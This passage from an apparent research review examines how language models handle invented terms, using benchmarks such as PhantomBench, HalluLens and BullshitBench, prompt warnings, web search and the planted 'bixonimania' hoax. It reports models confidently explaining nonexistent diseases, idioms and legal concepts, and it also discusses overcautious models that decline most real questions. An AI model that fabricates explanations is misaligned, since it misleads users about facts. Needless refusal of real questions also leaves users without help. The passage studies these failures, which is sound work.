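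Size had an uneven effect. In the Qwen 3 family, the average rate over all the questions fell from 21.4% for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to 7.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 18.3% for the largest (32 billion). Llama 3's rate rose from 8.2% at 8 billion parameters to 21.7% at 70 billion. Models trained on texts from a particular field also had mixed results.

A larger model was presumably trained on more text about the parts of each foil, so it has more material for an explanation. But it may also be more likely to answer any question. Testing foils alone can't separate these possibilities, because a general tendency to answer should also appear with real terms.

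### Foils and rare real terms

Jung and Gonen therefore also asked eight models about real terms and names. The common ones appeared at least 500 times in the text collection and the rare ones no more than 15 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, how often models abstained on foils correlated .78 with how often they abstained on rare items, but only .31 with how often they abstained on common ones.

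The models also abstained in similar ways on foils and rare items. An abstention could express doubt, suggest a misspelling, ask for context, guess from the parts of the name or avoid the detail in question. For the typical model, about 9% of the abstentions on foils would have to change category to match the mix for rare items, compared with 43% to match the mix for common items.

This fits the finding that Gemma 2's "unknown" signals respond to real songs released after its training. A model seems to treat an invented disease much like a real one it has hardly read about. Foils can therefore help predict whether a model will answer questions about rare diseases, where a researcher would otherwise need an expert to check each answer. They don't predict whether the answers will be correct, since a model may explain a rare disease correctly but can't do so for a foil.

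The same finding suggests that if a model can barely tell rare terms from nonexistent ones, training or prompting it to reject more foils will probably make it reject more rare terms as well.

### Caution and selectivity

Most of the models in PhantomBench distinguished foils from common real terms. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on foils, also tended to abstain more than others on real terms. Jung and Gonen show the rates in a chart but don't list them, so readers can't calculate d′ and c exactly.

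*HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, allows a rough estimate of how often 13 older models accept invented terms. The researchers created one group of 8,000 names by mixing those of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked them against a database of species and a list of 250,000 medicines. The other group contains 1,950 invented businesses, events and products. Models often recognized names they had invented themselves, so the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them. They then used a web search to remove any name that existed.

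A separate HalluLens task has 5,000 short questions about facts in Wikipedia and measures how often each model declines to answer. In the table, any answer to one of these questions counts as a hit, and any acceptance of a foil counts as a false alarm.

| Model | Real questions answered | Foils accepted | d′ | c, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 42.3% | 1.93 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.2% | 6.9% | 1.31 | −0.83 |
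| Mistral 7B | 92.2% | 86.4% | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.3% | 36.9% | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9% | 13.2% | 0.16 | −1.04 |

GPT-4o accepted six times as many foils as the largest Llama model, but it also answered more than twice as many real questions, and its d′ is higher. Llama 3.1 8B accepted fewer foils than any model except the largest Llama, but its d′ is close to zero because it declined 83% of the real questions. Its rate in PhantomBench, the lowest of the six models, therefore seems to be due in good part to a general tendency to decline. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 52% of the real questions, which supports the idea that larger Llama models explain more foils partly because they answer more questions of every kind.

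These scores unfairly penalize cautious models because many of the questions about real items are obscure, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". A model may decline because it can't answer the question rather than because it treats the album as invented. When Llama 3.1 8B did answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, so declining was often reasonable. A better test would use the same question, such as "What is X?", for both foils and real items that the model can describe accurately.

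HalluLens and PhantomBench gave very different rates for the same models. Mistral 7B accepted 86.4% of the foils in HalluLens but only 50.5% in PhantomBench, even on the question about meaning. The corresponding rates for Qwen 2.5 7B were 49.4% and 11.0%. The two tests use different foils and different rules for judging replies, and the requests in HalluLens assume that the item exists ("Can you describe the printer...?"). A figure such as "models accept a third of invented terms" therefore means little unless the test is specified.

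All 13 models in HalluLens accepted a larger share of the mixed-up species and medicine names than of the invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the former and 18.7% of the latter. The regular format of species names probably makes them easier to accept, since a model can guess a safe description such as "a flowering plant from Mexico". It has less to base a guess on when asked about a small bookstore in Hong Kong.

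Gemma 2 models declined every question about invented medicines, but they did the same for real medicines. A researcher who tested only the invented ones would have concluded that Gemma 2 is excellent at detecting them.

### Does it count if the model notices the term is odd?

BullshitBench covers newer models and a wider range of companies. For *BullshitBench v2*, Peter Gostev, who publishes it under the name petergpt, wrote 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. He used thirteen techniques to make them nonsensical. One technique, referring to a plausible framework that doesn't exist, tests for overclaiming. Another applies a real mechanism where it makes no sense. A model that accepts that kind of question has made a mistake but hasn't claimed to know an invented term, so the overall scores measure something broader than overclaiming.

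Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply. A reply gets 2 points for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for raising a problem but still engaging with the premise, and 0 for accepting it. Arena, Gostev's organization, reported how often 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting clearly rejected the nonsense.

| Developer | Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|---|
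| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (several agents) | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

In May 2026, petergpt added the version of GPT-5.5 used for chat. It clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On an earlier set of 55 general questions, it clearly rejected only 8 and accepted 27, so its score depends heavily on which nonsense questions are used. Neither set includes sensible questions, so the scores don't show how often a model would wrongly reject one.

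The most contested grade is the 0 given to a reply that recognizes the problem but answers anyway. For example, one question uses an invented legal concept, "Fiduciary Intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this "is not a standard legal term", then proposed a definition and used it to build a scoring system for board resolutions. All three judges gave the reply 0.

In *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 published replies, Ashita Orbis objects that this grade treats a model that noticed the invention the same as one that didn't. The test's charts are labeled "detection rate", but the scores measure whether the model pushes back. Ashita Orbis also defends the scoring in part, because someone who receives a detailed scoring system from a model may well use it and forget the remark that came before it.

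Both positions are reasonable because they concern different failings. Gemini did not overclaim about "Fiduciary Intensity", since it said the term was not standard and offered its own definition. But it gave poor advice, because nothing in law supports the scoring system. The reply should therefore pass a test of overclaiming but probably fail a test of whether the user ends up misled.

The dispute seems to matter little to the ranking. Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 replies with failing grades for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. Giving each of these 1 point would raise DeepSeek's average from 0.43 to 0.48 and OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78, still far below Anthropic's 1.35. A broader search that included words such as "metaphor" brought the share to about 25%, but those words were more common in failing replies than in successful ones, so they are poor evidence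 that a model had identified the term as invented. Searching for phrases can also miss doubts that are worded differently.

The judges are a smaller source of uncertainty. They disagreed on about 30% of the replies. Gemini hardly ever used the middle grade, and GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models more leniently than the other two judges did. Claude did not favor Anthropic's models, so bias in its grading can't explain their lead.

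The dispute also affects how to interpret results on reasoning. Arena reports that more reasoning often made models worse at rejecting nonsense, perhaps because training for reasoning rewards solving whatever problem a model receives. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings and found that reasoning helped in 8 and hurt in 11. Reasoning tended to make Claude's replies shorter and other models' replies longer, and a warning is easier to miss in a longer reply. On one question, Gemini 3 Pro answered "There is zero attributable elasticity" without reasoning and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", assembled an answer from several theories and got 0. Reply length correlates only modestly with score (−.38), so it is probably only part of the explanation.

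In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) made nearly the opposite choice about hedged replies. They gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained an invented element such as a nonexistent bracket system. They counted a reply as fabricating an appliance or a treatment protocol only if it was at least 500 characters long and contained no hedging phrase. A reply that described the fake bracket in detail would therefore not count if it contained a single hedge.

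Allaf and Ozcan then sorted errors by what a dentist might do as a result. About 90% of the 500 replies contained a hallucination, most often a reference that the researchers could not verify, but only 13% contained one that could change a patient's treatment. The share of replies with any hallucination varied widely between models, from 73% to 100%, while the share with one that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models clearly differed on it. The researchers decided for themselves, after their main analysis, which errors counted as more harmful, and a different division would give different percentages.

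### Warning the model

The simplest remedy is to warn a model that it may be given false information. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 short, physician-checked medical cases, each containing one fabricated detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* lists some of these details, including a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called the "cardiac spiral sign". A model failed if it elaborated on the fabricated detail. One failing reply described "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes poor absorption of food.

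Six models accepted invented terms in 66% of cases on average, and a cautionary prompt reduced this to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53% to 23% with the prompt. The worst, which Medical Economics (2025) identifies as a smaller model derived from DeepSeek, failed more than 80% of the time without the warning. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, made no significant difference. That makes sense if the false explanation is the model's most likely answer, since reducing randomness would make it appear more consistently.

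A follow-up, *New model old risks sociodemographic bias and adversarial hallucinations vulnerability*, found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o. A single cautionary prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a much larger drop than GPT-4o's.

People also overclaim less when a researcher warns them about foils, though the effect was modest in the 2003 experiment. A warning could work by helping people and models recognize invented terms, or by making them less willing to accept any term, real or invented. Omar and colleagues' cases can't show which, because the rates cover only fabricated details, not real ones.

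Signal detection theory can help estimate how much the warning might also reduce acceptance of real terms. If the warning only raised GPT-5's threshold for accepting a medical detail, the threshold would have to rise by about 1.8 standard deviations to reduce acceptance of invented details from 65% to 7.67%. If GPT-5 accepted a real blood test 95% of the time without the warning, it would then accept that test only 43% of the time with it. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a fall from 95% to about 80%.

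This calculation is pessimistic, and the warning may well do more than raise the threshold. For instance, a model might check a suspicious term against what it knows only when the prompt tells it to be careful. But before adding such a warning, a hospital would need to know how often it leads the model to doubt real terms, and could measure this by including cases in which every detail is real.

### Asking first whether the term exists

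Models reject many more invented terms when asked whether a term exists than when asked what it means. GPT-OSS 20B explained 54.8% of the invented terms in PhantomBench but accepted only 4.1% as real when asked whether they existed. A program could therefore first ask the model whether a term exists, and request an explanation only if the answer is yes. If GPT-OSS 20B answered the first question as it did in PhantomBench, at most 4.1% of the invented terms would reach the second.

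Jung and Gonen did not test this procedure, and its value depends on how many real terms the first question would block. Suppose users ask about 1,000 terms, 20 of which don't exist. A model like GPT-OSS would explain about 11 of the 20 without the first question and at most one with it. But if the model also wrongly denied 5% of the 980 real terms, 49 users would not get an explanation.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the setting. A student can look up a term after an unnecessary refusal, but an invented drug interaction might hurt someone. Because models treat rare and invented terms so similarly, the wrong denials would also fall mostly on rare terms, which people are most likely to need explained. Letting the model search the web can help with some of them.

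### Training models to decline

Arena considers the ability to reject nonsense trainable, because results differ widely between companies and don't closely follow model size. Claude Opus 4.1 rejected 43% of the questions in BullshitBench, compared with 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI's models went from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. The models were probably trained differently, but these comparisons don't identify which part of the training matters.

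Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes more direct evidence. Models including GPT-4 went along with illogical medical requests even though they had the information to see what was wrong, and further training on such requests improved their replies. The requests did not involve invented terms, so it is uncertain how well the training would carry over to them. To reject an invented term, a model has to recognize that it has no knowledge of the term rather than use knowledge it already has.

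Training a model to decline can also make it decline too many real questions. Llama 3's training may have had this effect, since Llama 3.1 8B declined most of the real questions in HalluLens. Llama 3.1 70B declined 52% of them and accepted 24.0% of the foils. Its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, declined only 20% of the real questions but accepted 40.8% of the foils.

Llama 3.3 accepts more invented terms than the earlier model, mainly because it is more willing to answer. It separates the questions it should decline from the real ones better, with a d′ of 1.07 compared with 0.65. It also answered 40% of the real questions correctly, up from 30%.

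## Invented terms when the model can search the web

A model that doesn't recognize a term could look it up. If a search finds nothing, that is evidence that the term doesn't exist, and the evidence is stronger when people write a lot about things of that kind.

Suppose a model gives a term a 90% chance of being real, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a search finds a page about a real term 99% of the time and seems to confirm an invented one 2% of the time. An empty search then multiplies the odds by

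(1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.01

This leaves about an 8% chance that the term is real. If searches find only 70% of real terms, as they might for local sayings, the multiplier is about 0.31 and the chance falls only to 73%. An empty search should therefore be strong evidence that a drug called mebamectin doesn't exist, but only weak evidence that someone's grandfather never used a certain expression.

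Finding a page, by contrast, raises the odds that the term is real. With the first set of numbers, it multiplies them by about 50 (0.99/0.02), which removes almost all doubt, even if the page is a hoax.

### "A loose dog won't surf"

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type a made-up phrase into Google, add the word "meaning" and get a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above the ordinary search results. Slashdot's *Google AI Fabricates Explanations For Nonexistent Idioms* (2025) gives the example "a loose dog won't surf". Another made-up phrase, "you can't lick a badger twice", supposedly meant that you can't trick someone a second time.

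Journalists and bloggers soon tried their own made-up idioms. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* uses "You can't golf without a fish", and the Overview suggested that the fish might be a golf ball, because of its shape. The software developer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got the explanation that the well-intentioned can't stop a disaster.

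According to Slashdot, some of the explanations included links. People had only just invented the sayings, so the links must have led to pages about something else. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes a results page that included the Overview's explanation even though it also showed a notice that Google had found no results for the exact phrase.

Google told Android Authority that when someone makes a nonsensical search, its systems look for the most relevant results they can find and sometimes show an Overview to provide context. It called searches with little relevant material "data voids" and said it had made changes to show fewer Overviews for them. Hiding the Overview protects the user, but it doesn't make the model better at detecting that a phrase is new.

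Some Slashdot readers defended the explanations, saying that a person asked about the loose dog would also try to work out a meaning. That is a fair defense of interpreting the phrase, but not of presenting it as a saying that people use. Another reader posted a string of rustic nonsense that included "acting like a hogshead in the duckpond". Someone else posted an explanation of it as an idiom for clumsiness, and the original poster replied that their grandfather had said something similar about fools. A phrase with no search results may still be in use somewhere.

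It is hard to say how often Overviews still explain invented idioms. The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), points out that Google disputed an outside study of the Overviews' accuracy but has not published comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own.

Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots* asked three chatbots to define "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve". ChatGPT claimed that the phrase had caught on among Gen Z. Gemini noted that it was not a standard idiom, then interpreted it as a joke about having an ace up one's sleeve. Claude declined to define it. Only ChatGPT overclaimed, but one question each is not enough to rank the chatbots.

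### Does search make models more careful?

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without search. They matched questions that had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, with similar questions that had an answer. The false-premise questions test whether search helps a model reject a question, but they don't test overclaiming.

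With web search, the models correctly answered more of the matched questions (65.3%, up from 50.8%) but on average declined fewer of the false-premise questions (60.7%, down from 69.6%). More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3 3B, which declined 83.4% without search and 33.7% with it. The average for the other eight models fell only from 67.8% to 64.1%, and two of them declined slightly more often with search.

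Search results may explain this. Xie and colleagues found that models declined more often when the retrieved texts included negative evidence, such as a passage that contradicts the premise. But nobody writes a page to say that a term they have never heard of doesn't exist. A model that searches for an invented disease will mostly find pages about real diseases with similar names or symptoms, which it can use to write an explanation. More searching can add more of these pages. As the researchers raised the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, it declined fewer of the unanswerable questions. They mostly used a copy of Wikipedia for the searches, and the open web might give different results.

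In *From Intent to Evidence*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether a system can draw the right conclusion from finding nothing. In one of their four kinds of task, they ask the system about a fabricated report. They named this kind of task after Yoneda's lemma, a mathematical theorem from category theory by which an object's relations to other objects determine what it is. By analogy, a real report has a publisher, authors and other documents that refer to it, so a system that finds none of these should infer that the report doesn't exist.

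The best of the 16 systems averaged only 19.9% across all four kinds of task. The low scores came largely from questions that required long chains of evidence, so they shouldn't count against using search to detect invented terms. Some systems built for web research rejected fabricated premises about as well as reasoning models did. Current systems therefore seem able to draw the right conclusion from an empty search, though not yet reliably.

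### How bixonimania became a disease

All of this assumes that nobody has written about the invented term. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the internet ends up in a chatbot's answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids. They began writing about it on the blogging site Medium in March 2024 and posted two preprints, on April 26 and May 6.

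The preprints were obvious fakes. The name of their lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports that the team recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding its "work in advanced trickery". A specialist would also notice that the "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which is mostly green to red, and that the participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. The reference list includes two papers on bixonimania from 2023, before the disease was invented.

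Chatbots were already describing the invented condition in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Nature's later report.

| System | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | April 2024 | "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| Google Gemini | April 2024 | A condition caused by too much blue light |
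| ChatGPT | April 2024 | Told users whether their symptoms might be bixonimania |
| ChatGPT | March 2026 | Probably a made-up or fringe label |
| ChatGPT, a few days later | March 2026 | A real disease |

Perplexity, an AI search engine, also treated the disease as real, as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

Some of these answers were responses to questions that named bixonimania, and others to descriptions of symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots given only the symptoms first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

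She attributes the result mainly to training, since developers train models on text that Common Crawl, a nonprofit, collects from the web. Training may well explain later answers, but the first ones came within weeks of the first blog post and before the second preprint, and developers usually take months to train and release a model. If the April answers drew on the team's texts, the chatbots more likely found them through a live search.

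Three dermatology researchers then cited one of the preprints in an article in the journal Cureus. Osmanovic Thunström says the article described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She thinks this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

Cureus retracted the article on March 30, 2026, after Nature asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. Nature published its report on April 7. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, almost two years after posting it. Only *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) remains, a notice about "fabricated and non-authentic content" that still names the invented authors.

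OpenAI told Nature that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. The two contradictory answers from March 2026 are weak evidence for or against this claim, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Several chatbots began to answer correctly after Nature's report, but by then the web was full of articles calling the disease a hoax. The British charity Full Fact found that chatbots got a fake picture of a Ryanair plane wrong, then corrected themselves after the charity published a fact check. A chatbot that picks up published corrections may still accept an invented disease that no one has debunked yet.

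### Misinformed or overclaiming?

A chatbot that repeats the preprints' false claims about bixonimania has been misinformed by a source, whereas one that explains "a loose dog won't surf" as an established saying overclaims, because it has no source. Google (2024) made a similar distinction when it defended some of its early Overviews. It said that one had "faithfully linked" to one of the few websites that addressed the user's question, and that others had repeated jokes from discussion forums, such as using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

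The details of an answer can help show whether a model drew on the planted texts or made up an explanation. The word "bixonimania" does not suggest blue light, so if Gemini named that cause when the question had not mentioned it, it almost certainly drew on the hoax. Copilot's "intriguing and relatively rare condition" would fit any unfamiliar disease, so a model could have written it without a source. Researchers could get clearer evidence by inventing two equally plausible diseases, publishing texts about one and keeping the other private. How often a model explains the private one would show how often it overclaims, and any additional explanations of the published one would show the effect of the planted texts.

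The distinction matters because a model that overclaims needs to notice that it has no source, whereas a misinformed model needs to judge its source better. Judging sources is difficult when a false claim looks professional. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues of 20 models, in which safety filters could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones written in clinical language. But the preprints also stated plainly that the participants were made up, so a model that weighed their content and not only their style had enough information to reject them.

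The Cureus article was based on misinformation if its authors read the preprint, but Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that they had not. In that case they implied knowledge they didn't have, though they may still have learned of the disease from someone else's summary or from a chatbot. They would have overclaimed only if they presented bixonimania as a condition they knew without having any source for it. The retraction notice doesn't explain how the reference got into the article, so it would be unfair to assume that they overclaimed.

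### When a foil stops being unknown

Once someone publishes a foil, it is no longer unknowable, and a model's response to it can mislead a researcher in either direction. A model trained on Nature's report may reject bixonimania because the report describes the hoax, and would look better at spotting invented diseases than it is. A model whose training data included the preprints but not the report may accept the disease and look worse than it is. The badger idiom is also a poor test, because a search for it finds articles about Google's mistake. The human questionnaire has the same problem, since psychologists have printed foils such as "cholarine" in articles that may be in a model's training data.

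Search makes this problem more urgent because a model may find the foil, labeled as fake, on the day researchers post their test online. Without search, a model can learn the foil only when its developers train it on newer text.

Foils can also enter the published literature without anyone planting them. In an audit of biomedical papers in the PubMed Central database, Topaz and colleagues flagged thousands of references that seem to have been fabricated, including 18 of the 30 in one paper on urinary surgery. A careful user who searches for one of these titles to check that it exists will now find a published paper that cites it.

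Test builders can respond by making new foils for each test. *HalluLens* does this for its invented animals, medicines and businesses, so that developers can't train a model on the exact names in advance. Searching for existing uses of the foils, as Jung and Gonen did, also helps, but it can't protect a foil after publication.

New foils make it harder to compare results over time. If a model accepts 30% of one batch and a later model accepts 20% of another, the second batch may just have been less convincing. Researchers can avoid this by giving both models the same new batch, or by keeping one batch private and reusing it. A private batch stays unknown for longer, but outsiders can't check whether its foils are plausible or whether some exist. If researchers generate new names from a published recipe, developers can use the same recipe to make practice foils. A model trained on enough of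 them might learn to recognize the style of the names without getting better at noticing what it doesn't know.

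## Whether domain knowledge makes models more susceptible

Training a model on real medical texts might reduce overclaiming more than training it on practice foils, because if the model has seen most real diseases, an unfamiliar one is more likely to be invented. But the same texts also teach it how diseases are named and described, which makes an invented one easier to explain. People face the same trade-off, and whether they overclaim also depends on how much they *think* they know. In models, researchers have mostly studied the effects of actual and perceived knowledge separately. Some have compared models with more and less training in a field, and others have asked models to rate their own competence.

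### Models trained in medicine and law

Jung and Gonen compared three specialized models with general models of the same size. They tested the medical pairs on 1,102 invented medical terms and the legal pair on 725 invented legal terms, such as "contempt bonis" and "affirmoxy". The table shows the share of replies in which the model did not abstain, averaged over PhantomBench's four basic questions.

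| Field | General model | Specialized model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% | −42.9 points |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B v0.1: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% | +9.2 points |
| Law | Mistral 7B v0.1: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% | +25.9 points |

With this many foils, chance is unlikely to explain any of the differences. But three specialized models are a small sample, and two of the comparisons use the same general model.

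General models also differ from one another by as much as these pairs do. Mistral 7B v0.3, a later version of the same general model, accepted 42.3% of the 725 legal terms, 21.5 percentage points less than v0.1. Qwen 3 8B accepted 10.1%. On a similar mix of medical terms, Qwen accepted about 7%, compared with MedGemma's 47.2%, although Qwen is twice MedGemma's size and also tends to decline more questions about real terms. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model will accept fewer invented diseases than a general one.

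The table does not establish that medical knowledge helped one model and hurt another, because different teams built the three specialized models and their methods differed in more than the amount of medical or legal text. For example, Google developed both MedGemma and Gemma 3, and may have improved how MedGemma handles uncertainty while training it on medicine.

Specialized training can also undo earlier training. Chat models learn much of their habit of declining in the late stages of development. If developers train a finished chat model further on plain legal text, it may lose some of that habit, drift back toward continuing whatever text it receives, and so accept more invented terms. Training on text unrelated to law, such as a large collection of cookbooks, might have the same effect.

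Training may also teach a model a new habit. A model that practices answering medical questions may have to state many facts it had not learned before, and could learn from this to answer whether or not it has any basis for doing so. If so, how developers trained the model would matter more than what it learned about medicine.

Testing the models outside their own fields would help distinguish between these explanations. If SaulLM has become more willing to answer questions in general, it should also explain more invented diseases than Mistral does. If the cause is something it learned about law, the increase should be mostly limited to legal terms. Jung and Gonen report results for each specialized model only in its own field.

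The lack of real terms is a more serious gap. Jung and Gonen compared foils with real terms for eight other models, but not for the specialized models or their general counterparts. They also left legal terms out of that comparison because none of the real legal terms in their collection was rare enough.

Without real terms, even the direction of the results is hard to interpret. MedGemma accepts fewer foils than Gemma 3 4B. If the only reason is a stricter threshold, that threshold is about 1.4 standard deviations higher. In that case, if Gemma explains 98% of common medical terms, MedGemma would explain only about 76%, and doctors would probably find it less useful.

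BioMistral, by contrast, could be slightly better than Mistral at telling real terms from invented ones even though it accepts more foils. Suppose Mistral explains 70% of rare medical terms and BioMistral explains 85%. BioMistral's d′ would then be 0.33, compared with 0.09 for Mistral.

The specialized models are small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and BioMistral and SaulLM date from 2024. General training already gives larger current models a good deal of medical and legal knowledge, so further training in either field might affect them differently.

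### Invented bacteria

A test from microbiology comes closer to the human questionnaire because it asks models for ratings. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, had 57 models say how much they knew about 200 invented bacteria. A model could claim limited, moderate or extensive knowledge, or answer "NA" if it had no information or the species was not a recognized one. The names came in four kinds, with 50 of each:

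- two English words, such as "Amber Field"
- two Latin-sounding words, such as "Solispira lumina"
- a real genus with an invented species name, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum"
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Temporibacter coli"

About a third of the 11,399 replies claimed some knowledge, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. According to Helmholtz HZI, the weakest models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in about 65% of their replies, while the leading models did so in at most 0.5%.

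The wording of the question affected some models much more than others. Llama 3 8B claimed to know 98% of the species when the prompt listed only the three levels of knowledge. Adding an "NA" option barely lowered the rate, to 97.5%, unlike the "don't know" button in the German survey of invented organizations. The rate fell to 74% when the prompt also defined each level, for example by how many scientific articles exist about a species. Larger models such as GPT-4 claimed to know very few species with any of the three prompts.

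All 57 models received the prompt with definitions, which also warned that a species might not be real. The leading models' low rates were therefore measured under favorable conditions, and we can't tell from them how the same models would respond if someone simply asked what *Mycobacterium ferrum* looks like under a microscope.

Münch and colleagues also had 22 of the models rate their knowledge of 3,884 real species. GPT-4o-mini claimed extensive knowledge of 1,391 species, and GPT-4 of only 111. GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with the number of Google results for each species (.70) than GPT-4o-mini's did (.36). The models gave the same rating to only 91 species, including the well-studied *Escherichia coli*.

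GPT-5-nano rejected 199 of the 200 invented species, the most of any model, but it also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did. Part of its success therefore comes from answering "NA" more readily. The larger GPT-5 rejected 195, a difference too small to rank the two. But GPT-5-nano presumably has less knowledge of microbiology, so a model apparently doesn't need unusual knowledge of a field to reject invented terms from it.

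These data could support a comparison much like the finance experiment with people. The share of real species that a model claims to know extensively would serve as its self-perceived expertise, and its accuracy on traits such as cell shape, which the researchers also tested, as its real knowledge. We could then test whether, among equally accurate models, those with higher self-perceived expertise accept more invented species.

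Such an analysis would still be rough. With 22 models, a correlation must be at least about .42 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company are not independent of one another. A correlation also would not show that rating its own knowledge highly caused a model to make false claims, because a model that tends to choose high ratings would give them to both real and invented species.

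### How models rate their own competence

A model's own rating of its knowledge is less useful. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models place themselves between 464 pairs of opposite traits on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly all put themselves close to "knowledgeable" and "competent". Ratings this similar can't explain why some models accept far more foils than others.

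The ratings may also reflect how people write about AI. Prama and colleagues found that knowledge and competence were the two most common themes in developers' written descriptions of how their models should behave. Some of the other self-descriptions were incoherent. Llama 4 rated itself as kind and respectful but also as traitorous and incompetent, so it would be a mistake to read "incompetent" as modesty.

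The researchers contrast the models' confident self-ratings with cases such as Mata v. Avianca, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The contrast illustrates well why a model's self-rating deserves little trust. But the researchers did not measure hallucination in the models that rated themselves, so they can't say whether higher ratings went with more hallucination.

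Confidence in particular answers varies more than these general ratings do. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models yes-or-no reasoning questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. People who answered a sample of the same questions overestimated theirs by only four points, expecting to get 70% right and getting 66%.

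People were also better at recognizing when they were unsure. When confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 25 points for the more accurate GPT models, but only about 5 points for people. Sun and colleagues conclude that making models more knowledgeable is unlikely to remove overconfidence, since the more advanced models were more accurate but their accuracy fell especially steeply as their confidence fell.

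They suggest that a person who sees the name of a Roman emperor in a question may realize that she knows little Roman history, whereas a model has no way to detect what its training left out. The claim about models is too strong, because Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku have signals that mark particular names as unfamiliar. But the person in the example is relying on her sense of how much she knows about a whole subject, which makes her more careful. This is also self-inference, but its effect is the opposite of what the easy geography quiz produced.

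Researchers have also tested models for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability the most. In *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and rated their confidence. They were most overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog.

A model can show this pattern just by being equally confident in every field. For example, a model that is 80% confident about every programming language will be overconfident by 50 points in COBOL if it gets 30% right there, and underconfident by 10 points in Python if it gets 90% right.

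The researchers also trained models on either one programming language or eight. The reported correlation between overestimation and performance was .78 before this training, .92 after training on one language and .83 after training on all eight. The researchers interpret this as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect in models specialized in one language. However, a positive correlation means that models overestimated themselves most where they performed *best*. The researchers acknowledge this at one point, but it contradicts their main conclusion. With only eight languages, the rise from .78 to .92 could easily be chance.

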